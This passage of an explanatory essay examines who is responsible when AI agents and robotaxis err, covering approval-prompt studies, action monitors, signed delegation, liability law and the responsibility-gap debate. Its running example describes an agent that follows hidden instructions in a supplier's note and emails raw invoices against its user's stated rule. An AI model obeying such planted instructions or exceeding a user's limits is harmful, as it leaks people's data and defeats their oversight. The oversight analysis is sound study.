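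Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. These findings are consistent with people gradually switching from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, which would be a move from level five to level six in Sheridan and Verplank's terms.

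Moving from approval prompts to automatic approval changes what a user's silence means. If the user steps away, an agent that needs approval stops and waits, while one with automatic approval carries on, and the log of the turn looks the same as if the user had watched every step. Experienced users left about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those turns they were watching.

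The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch an agent closely for 45 minutes. These figures are almost a year old, and agents now take on much longer tasks.

The agent often chooses when to consult a person. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an agent that has confidently misunderstood the task won't ask them. A robotaxi's requests for help have the same weakness.

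Anthropic's text, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts, suggests that experienced users approve automatically because of "a steady accumulation of trust", though some may just be setting the product up the way they like it. *Let the Agent Do It?* offers a less flattering explanation. Its participants said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when a deadline was close.

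Attribution depends partly on why the user approved. A user who has tested an agent and trusts it has chosen to delegate. When a user approves because they are worn down by prompts, the company that designed the prompts has contributed to that choice. Usage data can't separate these two cases. It also has a selection effect, since people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it.

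Approval rates are even less informative. A high rate, such as the 93 percent that Resilient Cyber cites for Claude Code's prompts, doesn't show that users approve requests without checking them. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe and users approve 91.7 percent of the safe ones, the overall approval rate will be about 92 percent whether they approve more than half of the unsafe requests or none of them.

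### Experiments with approval prompts

To test whether people catch bad requests, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about planted requests that broke the user's stated rules. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs. The first was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's actions so far. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the important ones together, in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

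| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| With instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| With combined statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

With the ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The further gain from the combined statement is promising but uncertain, because the range of plausible effects includes zero. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each of the last two designs.

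Real users probably do worse than these volunteers, who knew their only task was to judge requests and saw a bad one half the time. But people may be more careful when the data are their own.

The better prompts also take twice as long to answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* mentions sessions with hundreds of prompts. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take almost two hours to answer, and many users would turn the prompts off long before that.

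Standing permissions are the obvious remedy, so Yan tested them on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. A second group had an AI model review the actions. The third group set standing permissions, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private data.

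The group that set rules had the weakest protection. The share of excessive actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action separately, and 14.5 points lower than the AI model's share. This was mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

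Fatigue is not an obvious explanation, because this group saw about 11 prompts each and the group that approved everything saw 18. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan compared whole designs and can't isolate the cause. The result is a warning to investigators, because these users were less well protected even though their logs would contain more evidence of human control than the AI model's. They had written the policy and approved most of the actions one by one.

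Software can take over some of the checking. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of cases in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43 to 5 percent. In the invoice example, such a monitor would enforce the user's one clear decision, to send only totals.

Other products let a second AI agent approve actions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's Codex that gives a separate reviewer agent the final approval of certain actions. An action logged as "approved" may therefore involve no human decision except someone's choice to turn the feature on.

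### What identifiers, signatures and traces can prove

After something goes wrong, an investigator first has to connect the action to an agent and the agent to a person. An *agent identifier* helps with this, roughly as a number plate does for a car. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes proposals for each running copy of an AI system to carry an identifier that links it to an accountable party, and a Visa protocol that lets shops verify agents that try to buy from them. An identifier shows which agent acted, but not who was directing it or what they had asked for.

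*Signed delegation* adds the user's authority. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, it should let an outsider verify that the other party is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The user creates a digital authorisation for one agent, and the service that the agent contacts checks this authorisation before cooperating. South and colleagues compare this to how people already let a calendar app read their appointments.

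In the invoice example, all three checks would pass. The sender was an agent, it acted for the user, and the user had allowed it to send files. The signature would prove that the user had authorized the agent, but not that they knew what was in report.csv. It might even make the user look worse, since a signed permission seems more deliberate than a click.

Payment systems tie the signature more closely to the action. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, according to *Provable Authority*, the user authorises a transaction by signing a mandate that includes a code calculated from the transaction's contents. If the agent changes the order, the code no longer matches. The protocol also returns a receipt. This addresses Hossain and colleagues' concern that an agent may carry out a different action from the one the user approved. The protocol doesn't show that the user read the order before signing.

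Work passed between agents needs further limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews credentials with built-in limits, so that an agent can't pass on more permissions than it has. These limits would not have helped with the invoices, because the second agent needed only permissions the first already had. Bounded Agents, one of the systems in the review, also keeps a history of the session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. It could have stopped the email if someone had written a rule against sending out files made from raw invoices.

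VERA, another system in the review, lets an agent that several people have authorised keep its access as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. If one user withdraws authorisation and the agent then causes harm, an investigator has to know whose authorisation was still valid.

A *trace* is a record of the tool calls an agent made, with their details, order and results. It is the best evidence of what happened if the software around the agent writes it. Hossain and colleagues' recorder never relies on the agent's own account of its actions, which may be wrong. In the invoice example, a trace would show the second agent opening the supplier's note and then copying the rows. It would not show what the user saw, so a full decision record also needs the prompt as it appeared on the screen and how long the user spent on it.

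Labels on AI-written code are the weakest of these tools. A coding agent can list itself as co-author of each saved set of changes, as Claude Code does by default. The label shows that the agent took part, but not which lines it wrote, what the person told it to do, or how much the person rewrote afterwards. A missing label shows almost nothing, because anyone can delete the label or copy the code out of a chat window.

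Buyers depend on developers to disclose which of these records a product keeps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents across six categories, including autonomy and control. It was needed partly because even basic questions, such as who develops the most important agents and where people use them, had no clear answer. The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers wrote a great deal about what their agents could do and much less about safety. For attribution, the most useful disclosures would be which actions need approval by default, whether a person or a model gives it, and what the log records.

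### Who found the enzyme system?

People also argue about attribution when an agent does something good. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. One of these systems, whose function is still unknown, has a long series of DNA repeats that resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

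Anthropic's accounts of how much humans contributed vary. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding the system "autonomously" and "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares this with other statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Claude most, but not all, of the credit. According to the technical report, the first phase was a search that ran "without human intervention" and ended with reports to human reviewers. In the second phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

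These statements are compatible if the discovery happened in the first phase. Some biologists would place the discovery later. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. By that standard, neither Claude nor Anthropic's scientists have discovered much yet.

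Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, disputes both who was first and how independent the agents were. He told CNN in October that his team's unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The team had shared some of it with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

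Mestre's team may well have seen the repeats a year earlier, but Claude could still have found them without help. Mestre is inferring human direction without access to Anthropic's records, though the inference is reasonable. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic also mentions in its announcement that a single team does everything "from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab". Training a model in biology is a human contribution that a count of prompts doesn't include.

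The initial prompt is the most important evidence, and its content matters more than its length. If the scientists told the agents to start from that type of enzyme and look for repeats nearby, they had already made the most important choice. If they asked only for anything unusual, most of the judgement was Claude's. Anthropic could test how much the experts' wording contributed by running the search again with a prompt from someone who knows little biology and checking whether the agents flag the same system.

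### People posting as AI agents

People were probably behind many of the posts on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents there seemed to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity, and newspapers around the world reported it.

Li (2026) collects the early evidence in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Security researchers found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and it showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. Journalists found that the same flaw let a person post as any agent. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) adds that linking an agent to a human operator was optional, so some accounts had no known owner.

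Li then tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. Most agents on the site ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, for example every four hours. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person may prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Three posts within an hour, followed by a night's silence before the next, give a value well above 1.

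Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 percent of accounts looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Of six topics that spread widely, four came from accounts with signs of human involvement and none came from a clearly autonomous account. Four coordinated accounts produced 32 percent of all comments.

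These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of those in the data. Timing is also indirect evidence, since a faulty server can make an agent post irregularly and a person can schedule posts four hours apart. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular accounts came back first. But owners had to log their agents in again by hand, so the order of return shows which owners were paying attention, not who wrote the posts. Two other signals, the posts' content and the owners' profiles, had no significant relation to timing. Li takes this to mean they measure different things, but it also means they don't confirm the timing result.

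An account that posts at regular intervals may still be expressing its owner's ideas. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's personality and topics, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". An owner who writes "you believe that machines should rule" into such a file and never edits it again has contributed a good deal to every later manifesto, even though the timing of the posts would look autonomous.

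Signed delegation would have helped Moltbook establish who owned each agent, and limits on posting would have slowed the spam. Keeping people from posting as agents is much harder, because a signature shows only that the sender had the agent's key, and the owner has that key too.

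## Who is legally answerable?

A court can order a company to pay for a crash without finding out whether its software or its remote assistant made the mistake. This is possible where legislators have specified in advance who is answerable, usually the company that makes or runs the system. Elsewhere, the victim or the prosecutor has to show that someone was at fault, so it matters who decided.

### Naming the party in advance

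The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes two parties answerable, though one company can be both. The *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the developer or manufacturer, must ensure that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. A *licensed operator* must detect and deal with problems on journeys where nobody on board is in charge.

If an authorised vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the regulator will be able to fine the self-driving entity without showing that anyone was careless. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes one exception, for violations caused entirely by the operator's breach of a licensing requirement. If the remote assistant had given the wrong answer about the Austin school bus under these rules, the self-driving entity would probably still have been liable for the fine, because an assistant's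 mistake does not necessarily breach a licensing requirement and the software may have contributed.

Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer pays the victims when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so they don't have to wait for the companies to settle who is liable. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the government on the law of England and Wales, recommends extending this to crashes caused by remote driving. The fault might lie with the driver, the company, the mobile network, a software supplier or a hacker, and the Law Commission thought it unrealistic to expect an injured person to find out which. The Department for Transport has so far said only that insurance "may also need to cover" remote human intervention.

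The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also protects some people inside the vehicle. A *user-in-charge* sits where they could take control while an authorised feature drives. This person commits no offence if the vehicle speeds or drives dangerously. The protection can continue after they take over. If the vehicle moves into the wrong lane and hands back control a moment before a collision, the person is safe from prosecution provided they then drive as well as a careful driver could have.

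The immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. It does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked vehicle that the person has left. The person must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which will be difficult without the vehicle's log.

Most of this is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit scheme for passenger services began on 15 May 2026, but much of the rest depends on further regulations. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. As of October 2026, companies were testing cars in London but had not launched a driverless passenger service, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous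 transport in London?* (2026).

Germany relies on an older rule that the *keeper* of a vehicle must compensate people it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is roughly the person or company that runs the vehicle at their own expense. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, note that the country's law on autonomous driving likewise makes keepers, not drivers, responsible. They add that a private owner could hardly fulfil its duties, so the keeper will usually be a company.

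German law also requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch off the autonomous function and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can get past only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and waits for approval. The supervisor must assess the proposal before approving it, and the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre specified by the supervisor if it would endanger people. The Bundestag's research service lists the supervisor as a new liable party, but a victim can claim from the keeper without proving that the supervisor made a mistake.

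California's new rules make the manufacturer answerable, at least for traffic violations. Police officers who stopped a driverless car used to have no driver to ticket. They can now issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to pass it to the state's DMV. Covington, a law firm, says these notices start on 1 July 2026, although the California Assembly Transportation Committee gives 1 January.

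The notice carries no set penalty, and the committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with the notice. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the manufacturer to report its own violations. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet or suspend its permit, but no fixed number of notices triggers this, whereas a human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence.

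A bill in Washington, DC, would go further and make the operator the legal driver. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that the bill would also presume the vehicle was in control if its ADS had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash. In crashes like Tesla's, where a remote driver took over from the ADS, that presumption could be factually wrong but still identify the right company.

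### Where advice becomes driving

All three jurisdictions distinguish between advising a vehicle and driving it, but the distinction matters more to the remote worker than to the victim.

| Place | Who answers for the vehicle | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The self-driving entity or operator; the insurer pays victims first | Not a driver | A driver, who can commit driving offences |
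| Germany | The keeper, even without fault | The technical supervisor is liable if the victim proves fault | Liable unless they prove they were not at fault |
| California | The manufacturer receives the police notice | Needs a driving licence and training | Also needs three years with a licence and a clean record |

Remote driving on public roads became legal in Germany on 1 December 2025, according to heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars*. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains that the company operating the remote-driving system counts as the keeper, and that the law treats the remote driver like one sitting in the car. A technical supervisor who takes over the steering therefore loses some legal protection. If an accident followed and the victim sued the supervisor personally, the supervisor would have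 to disprove carelessness, instead of the victim having to prove it.

The Law Commission calls the difference between advice and driving "a matter of fact and degree". It gives the example of a person who tells a vehicle to stop. The person has not driven the vehicle if it then changes lanes and pulls over by itself, but is a driver if the command only makes it brake in its lane, because they have in effect used the brake. Someone who presses a stop button may not know which the software will do.

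California distinguishes assistants from drivers differently. It requires remote assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop, so a Californian assistant just doing the required job could count as a driver under the Law Commission's test. The Law Commission would also call someone a remote driver if they have to monitor a vehicle "with a view to immediate intervention", and a vehicle that needs such monitoring can't qualify as self-driving under Britain's 2024 Act.

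The Department for Transport agrees with industry best practice that remote assistance should not be critical to safety. It adds that the ADS should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This is a reasonable rule for assigning liability, although a remote assistant's wrong answer can still affect safety, as in Austin.

Because the line between remote driving and remote assistance is so uncertain, it is sensible to make as little as possible depend on it. The Law Commission wanted one licence and one insurance policy to cover both. But it could not remove the difference in criminal law, where a remote driver can be charged with far more offences than a remote assistant, including careless driving and using a vehicle with bald tyres.

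To make this fairer, it proposed a defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed company. A court would compare the driver with a careful driver who had the same workstation and the same signal, however poor. Parliament did not include this defence in the 2024 Act's part on criminal liability.

### When a prosecutor needs a person

In the best-known prosecution over an automated car, the person in the driver's seat was convicted and the company was not charged. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

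The NTSB found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and had programmed its own system to wait a second before reacting to an emergency. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. In 2019 the NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

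Both inputs pass the but-for test. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death or made the crash less severe, and software that recognised the pedestrian in time might have done the same. A prosecutor nevertheless announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

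Only one person got a criminal record, but Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. It also ended its testing in Arizona and in December 2020 agreed to sell its self-driving unit to the driverless-truck company Aurora.

The British immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it protects passengers only in authorised vehicles that don't need watching. Uber's car was still in testing, and her job was to watch it. People employed to pay attention are the easiest to blame after a crash.

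A remote assistant abroad would be harder to prosecute. An assistant is not a driver, so most driving offences don't apply. A prosecutor would have to use a general offence such as manslaughter and show that a short answer given from a video image was grossly careless. Distance would also hinder the investigation. The Law Commission considered remote driving from Estonia or Belarus and concluded that British police would need the foreign authorities' help. They could not breathalyse a driver before he sobered up, inspect the office, or count on extradition. The Commission recommended making remote driving from abroad a crime and letting the police seize the vehicles.

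The Law Commission wants to ban remote work from abroad, but California allows it. The DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence is valid for such work, so both remote drivers and assistants can be outside the United States. If an assistant in Manila gave a wrong answer and a car in San Francisco injured someone, the victim would sue the American company. The police could ask to interview the assistant but could not compel an interview without the Philippine authorities' help, and extradition usually requires conduct that is a fairly serious crime in both countries.

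The assistant would probably avoid prosecution but might still lose the job, and investigators might never learn why the answer was wrong. The assistant's account could be the best evidence that the picture was too dark or the question confusing. A condition that assistants abroad must be available to investigators would therefore be more useful than a threat to prosecute them.

### Suing the company

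In Britain and the United States, employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, so victims often don't need to identify the careless employee. If either a remote assistant or an engineer must have been careless and Waymo employs both, the victim can sue Waymo without knowing which one was.

The rule has two weaknesses. If no employee was careless, the employer has no fault to answer for, and software is not an employee. A company is also generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, although a victim can argue that the company controlled the work or chose the contractor badly. The Department for Transport removes the second weakness for licensed operators, which will keep ultimate legal responsibility even if they contract out their remote operations.

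Product liability avoids the first weakness because it depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data.

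Two of its rules help a victim who doesn't know what went wrong. If the victim shows the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

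The directive also requires the manufacturer of a defective car to compensate a victim in full, even if someone else, such as a contractor's remote assistant, helped cause the injury. The manufacturer can try to recover part of that amount from the contractor. Liability is less clear if the assistant's answer was the only thing wrong. The directive covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for navigation, but courts have not yet decided whether a person answering questions is part of such a service.

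The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the builder whose wet concrete the delivery robot rolled through probably could not use it. The builder would have to rely on ordinary national law, which in many countries means proving that someone was careless.

American juries sometimes divide fault by percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ruled on a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone. The jury assigned him 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent, and awarded about $243 million against Tesla, most of it in punitive damages. Unlike Shapley values, these percentages don't come from a formula, so another jury could have divided the fault differently on the same evidence.

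### AI agents and decision systems

Companies have tried to blame the software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him.

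The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim a "remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The case also shows that a court may need to know little about how a system works to decide who is liable. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Moffatt won without anyone outside the company learning why the answer was wrong.

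California has put a similar idea into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Suppose an AI agent sends the raw invoices to the auditor against its user's instructions, and the auditor's copy leaks and costs a supplier money. The company that used the agent can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

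The statute removes only that excuse. The supplier would still have to prove its case, for example by showing that the company was careless. The company could argue that it could not have foreseen the hidden instructions in a supplier's note, or that the supplier who wrote them was partly to blame. AB 316 therefore ensures that a court looks for an answerable person or company, but it does not determine whether that is the developer or the user.

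The EU's AI Act intervenes earlier, by regulating the conditions under which people oversee AI. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

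These duties fall on the companies, not the reviewers. If an employer gives a reviewer ten seconds per job application and no power to reject the software's ranking, the employer has probably breached Article 26, even if the reviewer clicked "confirm" every time. For most companies, the fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Act itself gives a rejected applicant no compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025. EU lawmakers have also postponed the oversight duties until at least December 2027.

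Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This should catch more mistakes, but each reviewer may check less carefully because the other is there.

### Does fixed liability hide the cause?

If a company has to pay the victim no matter who made the mistake, the victim has no reason to find out who did, and the insurer may not either. Suppose the insurer pays £100,000 to someone injured by a robotaxi. Investigating whether the software or the assistant was at fault would cost £60,000, with a 40 percent chance of recovering the whole payment from the developer. The expected recovery is £40,000, so the insurer does not investigate. If one investigation could cover ten similar crashes, the expected recovery would be £400,000 and the insurer would go ahead. The causes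 of rare accidents are therefore the most likely to stay unknown.

A company like Waymo makes the software, runs the fleet and manages the assistants, so its insurer may have no one else to claim from. The company still has a strong reason to find the cause of a crash, because it will pay for the next one too. But it has little reason to share what it finds, even with competitors whose cars might make the same mistake. Fixed liability therefore threatens the public's knowledge of what causes crashes more than the company's.

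Fault-based lawsuits have not given the public much more information. They can force companies to hand over documents, but most end in settlements, as the Herzberg family's claim did. Most of what the public knows about that crash came from the NTSB, which has no power to award damages. The threat of personal blame also gives witnesses a reason to stay silent. Victims would lose a good deal from a return to fault-based liability, and the public would probably learn little from it.

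It is better to keep the fixed liability and have a separate body look for causes. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as inspectors in Britain already do for aircraft, ships and trains. The Department for Transport plans a "data-sharing firewall" so that the regulator who issues fines cannot demand the inspectors' evidence. An assistant could then admit to having barely looked at the screen without giving the regulator evidence against their employer. The two bodies may have to collect some evidence twice, but that seems acceptable if it helps the inspectors get honest answers.

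Inspectors can only examine records that companies have kept. The Law Commission wants companies to keep basic data for at least 39 months, slightly longer than the three years people in England and Wales usually have to bring an injury claim. The minimum would cover when the self-driving feature was on, when the vehicle asked a person to take over, and when it detected a collision, but not the question a remote assistant received or the picture on their screen. Under the EU's disclosure rule, a company can't be made to hand over a picture it never saved, though the victim could then argue that the missing evidence makes the claim excessively difficult to prove.

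Liability rules of either kind also apply only once there is harm to compensate. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so nobody had an injury to sue over and no insurer had to pay. The public knows about the remote assistant's wrong answer because the NTSB chose to investigate.

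## Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible. Holding someone morally responsible means thinking it fair to blame them, or at least to demand that they explain what they did. Liability law doesn't answer the question, because a court can make a company pay for a crash that was nobody's fault.

### The argument for a gap

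The argument goes back to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. With ordinary machines, someone usually has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results of using it, and the manufacturer answers if the machine does something else.
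3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

Matthias's first example is remote driving with an extreme delay. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss, because the technician could neither see properly nor react in time. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle has software that learns which terrain is hard to cross. If it falls into a hole now, the technician didn't steer it there, and the programmer can reply that it acted on what it had learned on Mars.

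Matthias rejects having a person check the machine's decisions as a remedy, arguing in a footnote that nobody would need the machine if a human expert could supervise every one. The footnote doesn't mention remote assistance, a compromise in which one assistant can support dozens of cars because each needs help only occasionally. But the software largely determines when a person becomes involved.

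Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war, imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army of this risk, or if the aircraft has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery, but it would be unfair to blame the officer for a target that the machine itself chose. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to take the blame. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

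Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to abandon the rule as combat gets faster. Approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked "foe" relies on the software that labelled it, and if the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame. A remote assistant who approves a path after looking at the software's 3D picture of a street is in much the same position.

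The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people lose control when they can't predict a particular action. Matthias says statistics don't help, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error. But people are often to blame for harms they could foresee only in general terms. A haulier who skips brake checks can't know which lorry will crash, but is still at fault when one does. Likewise, nobody at Waymo could have predicted the wrong answer in Austin on 12 January, but the company already knew its cars had trouble with school buses.

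### Many hands

Responsibility can also disappear when no machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that many of the usual excuses fail. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't be valid, because it would excuse everyone in turn. Executives who didn't know about a problem are still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the options. But even after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the total may be much smaller than the harm.

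Remote assistance can combine this problem with the one Matthias describes. Suppose a robotaxi injures a child after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. An engineer wrote a confusing question, a manager set a tight target for handling time, and a planner put too few people on the shift. The software sent its request just as a lorry was blocking the best camera. Each person was a little careless at most, and none could have foreseen the combination. Adding the assistant gave a person some control over the car, but it also added the engineer, the manager and the planner to the list of people who might be at fault.

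Thompson's remedy is to make specific people responsible in advance for how the organisation works. They need to be independent enough to criticise it and know it well enough to spot patterns. Doing both is difficult because the best knowledge often comes from friends inside. At a robotaxi company, such a person could review and change the questions the cars send and the number of assistants on duty. If they ignored repeated complaints about a confusing question, they would clearly be to blame for the next wrong answer.

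Thompson also criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to judge individuals, which he thinks made its report a poorer guide for later officials. The same objection can reasonably be made to accident investigators who don't assign blame, such as those planned in Britain. They can answer much of it by stating exactly who made each decision, identified by role, and what that person knew, while leaving punishment to others.

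### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators thought too much water was flowing through the system and shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. But a relief valve had stuck open, and their instruments gave misleading information about the water. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspaper headlines blamed human error.

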